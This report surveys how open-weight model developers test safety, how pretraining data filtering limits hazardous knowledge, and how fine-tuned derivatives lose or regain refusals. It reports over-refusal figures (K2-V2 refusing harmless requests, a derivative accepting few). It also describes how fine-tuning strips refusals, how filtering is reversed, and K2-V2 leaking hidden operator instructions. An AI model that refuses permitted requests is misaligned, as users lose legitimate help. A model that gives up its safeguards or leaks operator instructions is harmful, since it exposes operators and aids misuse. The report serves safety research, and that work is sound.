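Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that trust should come from independent researchers examining the evidence, rather than from a developer's assurances alone. The Swiss team, for example, could run its own tests, including WMDP, on OLMo, Marin and other models because their developers had published the weights. But research done after publication can't help a developer decide whether to publish. Ai2's argument is a strong reason to release evidence about a model that is safe to release, but somebody still has to establish beforehand that the model is safe to release.

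### K2: frank about its weaknesses

The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its researchers had fine-tuned an earlier model with 65 billion weights for safety, and in *LLM360 K2* (2025) they promised to refine that process. The report on the next version, *K2-V2* (2025), flags every safety dataset on which the model scored below 0.8 out of 1.

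Excessive refusal was one of K2-V2's weaknesses. The model scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench and 0.41 on another set of harmless requests with alarming wording. The researchers read its answers and found that it sometimes reacted to the wording and ignored the meaning. Apertus has the same fault, so two well-funded public projects with different methods had trouble teaching a model to tell dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

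The researchers also admit that a determined user can get past the refusals of even their strongest version. The third weakness was that K2-V2 readily reveals an operator's hidden instructions. The researchers consider this consistent with openness but accept that it makes the model less suitable for some commercial uses.

This is unusually frank, and it helps anyone deciding whether to deploy K2-V2 publicly. However, all three weaknesses concern how the model behaves as released. Knowing about them helps much less in judging what an attacker could do after removing the model's refusals, which would also remove the first weakness.

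### Marin: careful engineering, no safety tests

Marin, an open laboratory with roots at Stanford University, invites anyone who shares its aims to contribute. It publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works, so readers can follow a training run almost as closely as the people in charge of it.

Marin says in the official description of its 8-billion-weight model that the model "has not undergone any safety tuning or evaluation", and it makes a nearly identical statement about its 32-billion-weight model. It warns that people can easily get harmful content from these models, advises caution, and does not intend them to act without supervision. NVIDIA (2025), which hosts an instruction-following version of the smaller model, describes it as a research artefact or a starting point for developers who will add their own safety measures.

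The Marin team was evidently careful about whether its 32-billion-weight model would train properly. Its long retrospective explains how training became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, what the team tried, and what finally worked. Few companies publish their failures in such detail. The team did not apply the same care to whether people could misuse the model.

Releasing a base model without safety testing is fairly easy to defend, because most people who download one expect to train it further. It is harder to defend for the instruction-following version, which someone can use as a chatbot straight away. Marin's plain warning is still better than a vague claim of safety, because a company that reads it will know that it still has to do the testing, although a malicious user will see no reason to do any.

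### Training across scattered computers

Some projects spread training over machines that belong to many people instead of using one supercomputer. A well-documented example is INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained in 2025. Prime Intellect is a start-up, so it isn't a community developer in the sense used here, but outsiders supplied much of the computing, as they would in a volunteer project.

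In this kind of training, contributors' machines run the current model on practice problems and send back its attempts. A central system scores the attempts, adjusts the weights and sends out the new version. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes several checks to confirm that contributors ran the right model, did not select its answers dishonestly, and received an undamaged copy of the weights. Without these checks, a lazy or hostile contributor could spoil the training. They protect the training process rather than the people the model might harm.

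Spreading training across contributors' machines also makes it much harder to block a release, because contributors need the weights to do their share of the work and so have copies before training ends. A review like the Swiss one could hold back the final version, but not the nearly finished versions contributors already have. The developer would have to test the model before training starts and again at intervals, and stop sending out weights as soon as a result looked bad.

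The stakes were low with INTELLECT-2 because Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which anyone could already download. They would be higher if contributors trained a leading model from scratch.

### The projects side by side

A dash in the table means that the answer is unknown, not that the developer skipped the step.

| Project | Data published | Refusal training | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Worst-case test | Outside safety testers before release | Power to block release |
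|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Manual review, outside tests and WMDP | Partial: refusals removed | Three organisations | Yes, by its own rules |
| OLMo 3 | Yes | Yes | WMDP | — | — | — |
| K2-V2 | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Marin 8B and 32B | Yes | No | No | No | No | — |
| INTELLECT-2 | Not for the model it started from | — | — | — | — | Weak, since contributors hold copies |

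Still, these projects vary widely in how much safety work they do. The public Apertus project tested altered versions of its models, going further in this respect than most of the companies in Casper and colleagues' survey. Marin did less than the average company but was clearer about how little it had done.

### Carelessness, money or weak models?

A missing test is less worrying if the model is too weak to be dangerous. Xu and colleagues ran the same tests on the base versions of these models, which makes the models easier to compare. MMLU-Pro is a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

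| Base model | MMLU-Pro | WMDP (higher means more hazardous knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| K2-V2 70B | 45.4 | 59.2 |
| Marin 32B | 45.3 | 59.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 48.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Alibaba's model is smaller than any of the four community models but scores at least 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Someone looking for help with an attack would do better to download Alibaba's model. Releasing a community model of this kind therefore probably adds little risk, which is the best excuse for not running elaborate tests.

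Weakness isn't a complete excuse, because the gap in hazardous knowledge is much smaller, at roughly 10 to 14 points. It also doesn't explain which developers tested their models. Apertus has the lowest WMDP score in the table, but its developers arranged a manual review and three outside tests. Marin's developers ran no safety tests, even though their model scores higher.

A developer also has to run some tests to know, rather than guess, that a model is weak. WMDP costs very little to run compared with training, and the Swiss team routinely ran it on other developers' models. A poor result on an inexpensive test can be a good reason to skip an expensive one.

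Lack of money explains some of the rest. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), written by members of the project, reports that one person kept the training run going on most days, while large releases typically have hundreds of authors. Google also donated computing power. A team like that could run a standard benchmark, but it could hardly hire virologists or supervise professional testers attacking its own model.

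In August 2025, Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA to build fully open models for science, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*. The university in Abu Dhabi can afford to train very large models. Neither could plausibly say it has no money for outside testers, although the funding may come with other priorities.

The Swiss project also had plenty of computing power, with about 9 million hours of chip time set aside. But its connections were probably its most useful advantage for the safety review. Switzerland already had a laboratory for weapons hazards and a military cyber centre, and the Apertus team could ask them for help. A volunteer group with the same budget might not know whom to ask, or might get no reply.

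Carelessness, the remaining explanation, doesn't seem to fit developers who publish their own bad results. Many of them see a model as something to study and expect whoever builds a product on it to handle safety. This works reasonably well for accidents. A hospital that builds on Marin, for example, has its own lawyers, patients to protect and good reason to test the result. But when someone downloads a model to cause harm, no product developer is there to check how it is used. The original developer may be the only one who can assess the potential for such misuse in time.

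The argument that these models are too weak to be dangerous is also becoming less convincing. In November 2026, the university in Abu Dhabi released six new models, the largest with 375 billion weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares the largest with four open-weight models from around the same time, including GLM-5.2 and Inkling, and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools. These are the developers' own figures, and they admit that the model lags in expert-level science. That lag eases concern about biological risks more than about hacking, which depends heavily on coding. GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed models in AISI's hacking tests, so a university model that codes about as well needs a serious test of its hacking ability before release. The K2 team did test the model's safety, both in conversation and when it was using tools.

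Apertus could follow the same path. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its main defence against misuse is its limited ability rather than its refusals. It can't yet use tools while reasoning, and fixing that is one of their first goals for the next version. Orange Cyberdefense's reassuring result on hacking depended partly on the models' unreliability, so the team will need to repeat that test once the models become more reliable.

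## Can safety be built into the weights through training?

Refusals are a weak safeguard in an open-weight model such as Apertus because anyone with the weights can remove them, leaving the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can try to make refusals harder to remove. It can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker would have to find the material and train the model on it.

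Researchers judge both approaches by tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. They count that training in steps or in tokens. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and an algorithm then adjusts the weights. Tokens are the words and parts of words that make up the text.

### Refusals that developers tried to harden

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. Some were malicious, and others imitated a customer fine-tuning a model on harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, the most harmful result might come from a model that agrees to every request but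 is too damaged to help with any of them.

All 21 models complied with harmful requests when attacked, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that researchers had specially trained to resist this sort of attack. The team scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied, and every model's worst score was above 0.74. Ordinary post-training did not reliably protect models either. It seemed to make a difference in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, but in opposite directions.

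Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because people who test their own defence try the attacks they have thought of, while an outsider with different ideas and more patience may need only one that works. A resistance figure reported by a defence's inventors is therefore best read as an upper limit.

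The same weakness affects "unlearning", a family of methods that train a finished model to suppress its knowledge of a whole topic rather than just decline to discuss it. Further training tends to bring the knowledge back quickly, which suggests that unlearning didn't really remove it.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the other approach in *Deep Ignorance* and removed the material before pretraining. EleutherAI, a community developer, led the work jointly with Britain's AISI, and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman had the original idea. The team pretrained several models on 550 billion tokens each. All had 6.9 billion weights and the same design, so differences between them should mostly reflect what the team had removed from the data.

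The team targeted the fairly harmless biology that the WMDP test uses as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They started from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had classed as relevant. They used a language model to extract technical terms from each paper and check whether each term concerned biological risk. They also dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

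A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents containing fewer than two of them, which made up more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The search took so little computation that the team could run it on ordinary processors.

A small language model, trained as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. Some of the examples were scientific papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because dangerous facts on the web don't always appear in journal papers. The team set the classifier to reject any document with a probability above roughly 1%, preferring to lose harmless documents rather than keep harmful ones.

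The "strong" filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which used higher-quality, more scientific text. The "weak" filter was the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part, removing 4.96% of the documents there.

Even when the team used both the word search and the classifier throughout, filtering added very little to the cost. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and creating and running the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰:

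2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.0083, or 0.83%

About two-thirds of the filtering cost went to preparing examples for the classifier. Running the finished filter over the data accounts for roughly 0.25% of the training cost, so a developer who could reuse someone else's classifier would spend even less.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP is a rather poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four options together, and testers check which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

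| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder version | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing on the harder version, but only about halfway to that level on multiple choice. The remaining gap above guessing may partly reflect test-taking skill, since a model can rule out an implausible option without knowing the subject, but some of it may be knowledge that got through the filter. General ability hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly two points.

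These models were weak even without filtering. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test, then used its remaining resources to compare filters. It also didn't train them to hold conversations. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but it doesn't show how much safer filtering would make a leading model.

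### How much retraining the ignorance survived

The team next trained the models on the kind of biology text it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It reports that the filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. The filtered models also still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning soon undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic. This may be filtering's biggest practical advantage for an honest hospital or school that wants to adapt a model, because the safeguard doesn't disappear by accident.

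O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of training is not much work. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They also read the result less favourably, treating 10,000 steps as about what it takes to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood that much training.

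Both teams agree that an attacker would need suitable text as well as a computer. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suspect that dangerous material would be harder to collect than this relatively harmless substitute. If so, filtering mainly protects against people who lack the expertise to collect it. A state weapons programme would already have the experts, but it would also have less need of the model.

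An attacker can sometimes avoid retraining by giving the model the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract to read. Filtering had removed facts from their memory but had not made them worse at reading about biology, so the many current assistants that can search the web could find the missing facts there. The researchers reply that if the information is so easy to find, a person could look it up too. That is true of a single fact, but a model could still help someone who has found forty papers and doesn't understand them.

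Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so the two methods work better together than separately. But every combination failed when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the text. The team also tried to implant wrong beliefs by adding false biology to the training data, but this often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

The people who built the *Deep Ignorance* defence also produced its resistance figures, so those figures call for the same caution as the hardened refusals. *TamperBench* concentrated on refusals and did not test its attacks on filtered models. Stephen Casper co-wrote both studies and the review that found the inflated claims, so the three papers are less independent than they appear. O'Brien and colleagues have at least published their models, so anyone who doubts the result can attack the models themselves.

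### Replications on medicine and proteins

Three later studies support the basic finding that filtering selectively removes knowledge. They disagree a good deal about how long the effect lasts.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing documents left their largest models about as good at predicting medical text as unfiltered models trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only words and phrases left them about as good as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth. It also did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology, because a document that mentions a disease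 in passing can stay in the data.

They then retrained the models on medical text. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. Deep Ignorance also filtered whole documents, but it outperformed methods applied after training by more than tenfold. The studies used different subjects, measures and comparison methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, the smaller figure is a reason not to assume that every filter will last as long as EleutherAI's.

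Removing documents may also have made refusals less precise. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. Apertus and K2-V2 already refuse too many harmless requests, so their developers would want to check for this before filtering whole documents.

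The least encouraging figure for filtering comes from EPFL, one of the two universities that lead Apertus. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion weights. After retraining on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance*'s models supposedly withstood retraining on 3,000 times as many tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two papers measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its models knew facts.

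Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step on some of the removed documents that makes the model worse at predicting them. In a model with a billion weights, this raised the retraining needed from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, with little effect on general text and a modest loss in biology. That is about 20 times as much retraining, but still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

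Maiwald and colleagues, who include AISI staff, studied models that process protein sequences instead of language. Researchers usually release such models with open weights, and some could help people design dangerous pathogens. The team removed viral proteins from the training data. When they scaled the models from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, further training restored the missing ability for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so attackers would avoid most of the cost of collecting data, which O'Brien and colleagues hope will deter them.

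Nobody yet knows whether filtering will be easier or harder to undo in much bigger models. In the protein study, larger models needed more retraining to recover, even as a share of their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models got larger. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo filtering alone stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. The biggest model in any of these studies has 6.9 billion weights, compared with 375 billion in the largest K2-Horizon model.

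### Where filtering has achieved less

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data but saw no clear benefit. It reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

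This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The comparison mainly tests the effect of removing half the relevant papers, and a fact that appears in a hundred papers will still appear in about fifty. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document. They also compared otherwise identical models, whereas OpenAI compared two different products. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering's success may depend on how developers do it, but say that model cards often omit how much data they removed. The most likely lesson from gpt-oss is that partial removal does very little.

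Filtering training data seems to work best on subjects that depend on precise facts from a limited set of documents. It has done much less to stop models from being abusive or helping with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model doesn't need specialist facts to be insulting, as it does to explain virology. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it.

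Hacking knowledge may be the hardest to filter out of training data. A paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is fairly easy to separate from the rest of the web, but a page explaining a common memory error helps both attackers exploit it and programmers fix it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Removing everything useful to a hacker would probably remove much of what makes a model good at programming. That would be awkward for community developers, because coding is where K2-Horizon came closest to the best open-weight models.

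Filters also mislabel documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, EleutherAI's word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) treats accurate labelling as the main obstacle. It proposes confining dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training so the developer can delete that part before release, and cites evidence that this can work when the developer has identified as few as half of the harmful examples.

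Filtering errors are harder to control in larger datasets, since even a 2% miss rate can leave many unwanted documents in the data. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether more capable models, which learn from fewer examples, will need stricter filters. They also warn about the number of languages on the web. Deep Ignorance used English web text and a list of English technical terms. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,000 languages, so a similar filter would need word lists or classifiers for many of them, including some with few experts to check the results.

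### What small developers can use

If filtering adds less than 1% to the computing bill, a small developer that can afford to pretrain its own model, such as a university, can also afford to filter the data. The experiments needed to design a filter cost more. A $476,000 computing contract covered all of Deep Ignorance's pretraining runs, and the team used donated chips to develop its filters. A later project can build on the published code without repeating every comparison. It will still need to test its filter on a small model before the main run, because a bad filter may go unnoticed until training is over, and few universities could pay to start again.

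Volunteers who fine-tune or merge existing models can't remove documents from the data those models have already learned from, so they depend on whoever pretrained them. Only the large companies and a few community projects, including Apertus, OLMo, K2 and Marin, can choose what to leave out of the pretraining data.

Projects that already filter their training data often don't target hazardous knowledge. The Apertus team filtered for toxicity and privacy instead. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers also filtered out sexual content and personal data, and left more tailored filtering for individual harms to future models. A project with a working filter for toxic text already has some of the tools it would need to filter out dangerous biology, but it would still need experts to decide what counts as dangerous.

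EleutherAI was ahead of the large labs in explaining how to filter harmful material from training data. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several leading developers had mentioned doing this, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it worked.

Fully open developers also face a problem that closed labs avoid. If they publish their data before and after filtering, anyone can compare the two versions and find the documents the developer considered most dangerous, much as a normal changelog for LAION-5B would have listed its links to illegal content. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but kept the removed documents private. Maiwald and colleagues withheld more, including their models, filtered data and retraining code.

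## What happens to safety when others fine-tune a released model?

Most people who train open models start from one that somebody else has released. On 7 January 2026, Hugging Face listed 845 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and 617 adapters, which are small files of weight changes that a user adds to the original. Ai2's OLMo 2, a fully open model of similar size, had six fine-tuned versions and no adapters. Han and Takahashi (2026), of the Japanese public research institute NICT, took these counts in *Safety Direction Adapter* before testing how such changes affect a model's safety. A typical community derivative is therefore a company's model with somebody else's changes, and its safety depends on both.

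### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on 5,000 questions about contracts, each with a helpful answer. The training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. None of the examples contains a refusal, so if an adjustment also makes the model less likely to refuse a request for malware, nothing in the training corrects it. The firm tests the model on contracts, finds it much improved, and has no reason to test it on malware requests.

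In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model comply with more harmful requests, even when the user didn't intend it. Casper and colleagues note that several tampering experiments used the fine-tuning services that companies sell, so keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem. However, a company that runs such a service can inspect a customer's data and test the fine-tuned model.

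Han and Takahashi review several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. One is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If every new example opens helpfully, the model may stop opening with a refusal, and little else prevents it from answering harmful requests. Other research suggests that fairly small changes to the weights can move a model out of the range in which it behaves safely. Guardrails also seem to weaken more when the new examples resemble those used in safety training. In some experiments, fine-tuning on one narrow task made models misbehave on unrelated subjects.

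Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable them.

### From 2,688 derivatives to a dozen

Han and Takahashi began with four models of one to two billion weights that had many derivatives: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma 3 1B and a small DeepSeek model. They collected 2,688 derivatives and used keywords to discard those whose pages didn't seem to discuss fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to check how well the remaining 1,298 pages documented their models, and picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented ones. They scored eight altered versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, and later added four versions each of two larger models, with 8 billion and 27 billion weights.

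The researchers acknowledge that this is a poor way to find out how the average derivative behaves. Someone who writes a thorough description is probably more careful than someone who leaves the page blank, so the sample may look too safe. But the researchers also included deliberately unsafe models. The maker of one small Llama derivative had removed its refusals, and the maker of one small Qwen derivative had trained it on harmful data. Including these models makes the averages look less safe, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

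The researchers used 15 public tests and combined the results into four scores out of 100. The safety score comes from the share of harmful requests that a model answers:

safety score = 100 × (1 − share of harmful requests answered)

The cyber score applies the same formula to requests for help with hacking. The third score measures how often a model accepts harmless requests that may sound alarming, and the fourth measures knowledge and reasoning. Higher is better on all four. The table gives the score of each company's post-trained model, followed by the average of the altered versions.

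| Original model (altered versions scored) | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (8) | 55.8 → 50.9 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 | 16.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4) | 64.0 → 64.7 | 62.3 → 60.1 | 46.4 → 26.3 | 31.2 → 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4) | 64.6 → 66.0 | 74.9 → 66.6 | 35.1 → 31.3 | 36.5 → 23.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (4) | 55.0 → 52.7 | 66.5 → 66.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 | 51.4 → 43.0 |

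General ability fell in all four families, while safety fell in two and rose slightly in two. Han and Takahashi describe the damage as systematic but uneven, which seems fair, though the safety averages depend heavily on a few models.

### What lies behind the averages

The eight small Llama versions scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's post-trained version. However, one of the eight is the base model from before post-training, which scored 17.5 points lower. Meta hadn't yet trained it to refuse, so its lower score doesn't show that fine-tuning removed refusals. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

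Two of the other seven may also have had few refusals to lose. Han and Takahashi measured how far one block of weights in the middle of each model differed from Meta's post-trained version. The base model differed by 18.3%, as did a coding derivative and a conversational one called Aegis-SFT-DPO. The remaining five differed by at most 3.8%, and their average loss was only 0.9 points. The developers of the coding and conversational models seem to have built on the base model. If they did, much of the apparent damage came from starting with a model that had no safety training. That mistake would be easy to make, since the names of Meta's two files differ only by the word "Instruct".

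The Qwen average is misleading in the other direction. The four small derivatives averaged 0.7 points higher on safety than the original, but only because one of them, built to operate other software, gained 18.5 points. Its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests in general. The other three lost an average of 5.2 points on safety.

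Coding models best support the worry that innocent fine-tuning can weaken safety. Sushi-Coder, a small Qwen derivative trained on competitive programming, lost 13.5 points on safety and 15.8 on cyber misuse. A derivative of the 8-billion-weight Llama, trained on programming exercises, lost 13.3 and 14.9. Their developers presumably wanted only better code. But Vikhr-Instruct, a small Llama derivative trained to work through problems in steps, gained 6.2 points on safety and 11.6 on cyber misuse, with almost no change in how often it accepted harmless requests.

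All these scores are noisy. Three language models judged each answer and the majority decided, but in a check of nearly 276,000 answers, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. The judges plainly mislabeled some answers, marking ones that opened with an apology and a refusal as successful attacks.

The scoring rules can also make a broken model look dangerous. On HarmBench, one of the safety tests, an answer counts as compliance if it doesn't clearly refuse. When a 27-billion-parameter coding derivative answered one harmful request with a string of exclamation marks and other symbols, the judges counted it as harmful help. Since general ability fell across the board, part of the measured loss of safety may be a loss of coherence.

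Some unsafe models may look safer than they are. One derivative of the larger Llama scored 3.8 points higher on safety than the original, although its maker had deliberately removed its refusals. Either the removal didn't work well or the tests missed it. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same written instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have strengthened weak refusals. Someone running a derivative at home could leave that instruction out.

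Model size also limits what the audit can show about danger. A model with one billion weights contains too little knowledge to help much with a serious attack, even if it answers every request. The two larger families are more relevant, but four derivatives of each is a very small sample. The audit is good evidence that safety scores can shift by more than ten points in either direction after fine-tuning, but it is too small to show reliably how much they usually shift.

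Inspecting a model's weights is not a substitute for testing it. Han and Takahashi compared the internal direction associated with refusal in each derivative and its original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Sushi-Coder scored 0.97 despite its large losses. Across the small models, this measure was only weakly related to the overall drop in scores.

### A repair, and what it costs

Han and Takahashi also propose a way to restore refusals without further training. They run the original post-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activity at the end of each one. In each layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful average, which gives a direction, v, that they scale to a length of one. They then change certain blocks of weights, W, in the derivative:

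ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The term in brackets is W's contribution along v, and λ sets how much to amplify it. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for the small models, which makes that contribution 1.2 times as large and leaves the rest of W unchanged. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single chip. A user can then add the same repair to any derivative of that model, even if its developer never published the training data.

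On the small Llama versions, the repair raised safety by 8.5 points on average, to above the level of Meta's own model, but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 2.1 points. In the 27-billion-weight Qwen family, safety rose by 5.6 points, but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, and the average of all four scores dropped slightly. A cruder version of the method raised the small Qwen derivatives' cyber score by 26.8 points but left them accepting fewer than one in twenty harmless requests.

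The new repair left three of the small Llama derivatives worse overall. For one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, replacing the harmless prompts used to find the directions with everyday instructions turned the overall loss into a small gain, so there may be room to reduce the side effects. RESTA, an older method, already does better on side effects. It adds to the derivative the difference between the original model and a version stripped of its safety training. In the same tests, it matched the new repair's overall gain on the small Llama versions and slightly increased acceptance of harmless requests, but it improved safety less.

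The safety gain itself is uncertain. When Han and Takahashi used each of their three judges alone, the gain on the small Llama versions disappeared under two of them. They also found the directions and scored the repair using different prompts from the same 15 tests, so the repair may work less well on other kinds of requests.

The repair is meant for organisations that want to deploy a derivative responsibly, not for people who want a model without refusals. Han and Takahashi didn't test it against attackers who adapt their prompts or have the weights. They also warn that others could misuse the stored directions to weaken refusals, and plan to release the directions in stages for that reason.

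### What a derivative's page tells its users

A company choosing a derivative often has little to go on except its model card, which is its page on Hugging Face. The NICT researchers had a language model check 1,298 of these cards. Of those, 82% described the task, 28% named the training data, and only 147, or 11%, mentioned safety. Those 147 make up 5.5% of all 2,688 derivatives, which is probably closer to the true rate because the keyword search had already removed the cards least likely to mention safety. Even 5.5% is generous, since the researchers counted a card as mentioning safety if it said the developer had removed the model's refusals.

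A safety note is also a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Aegis-SFT-DPO has one on its card, and its developer trained the model on a content-safety dataset from Nvidia, yet it lost 14.2 points on safety and 29.9 on cyber misuse. The four small Llama derivatives with notes lost an average of 4.8 points on safety, while the three without lost 0.8. Seven models are far too few to suggest that writing a note does harm, but Han and Takahashi are right to tell users not to rely on one.

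The best-known figures on documentation come from *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024), a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models. People often cite it for the claim that 14% disclosed their training data and 18% reported on bias. The figures cover models of every kind, and the data come from February 2023, before most of today's derivatives existed.

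The 18% figure probably overstates the share of models across the whole site that reported on bias, because it comes from a sample of popular models. Pepe and colleagues counted training-data tags automatically across all 159,000 models, but they checked for statements about bias by reading 389 model cards, chosen from the most downloaded in each category. The median model in that sample had about 148,000 downloads, while the median model in the whole collection had none. Popular models tend to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites earlier work that graded the documentation of the 1,000 most-downloaded models above that of the 1,000 least-downloaded.

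Documentation has improved slowly, at least on risk. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that only 21,902 of 55,280 models had a card with any text in July 2022. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* reports that the share of cards with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years. It also finds that about 30% of models list their training data, roughly twice the figure usually quoted from the 2023 data, so these percentages evidently depend a good deal on which models researchers count and how.

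Users may not be asking for much more on safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, documentation and tutorials in 72, and bias and content moderation in four. Most of the 38 are companies' own models, and people worried about misuse may raise it elsewhere. Still, a volunteer who publishes a derivative without mentioning safety probably won't get many complaints.

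### When the second developer improves safety

A second developer can also make a model safer. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super on 11 March 2026, and *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b* (Nvidia, 2026) describes the Nemotron family as having open weights, training data and recipes. In December 2026, Inflection AI, the company behind the chatbot Pi, announced that it had post-trained the model. It says this cut unacceptable responses on child safety from 19% to 1%.

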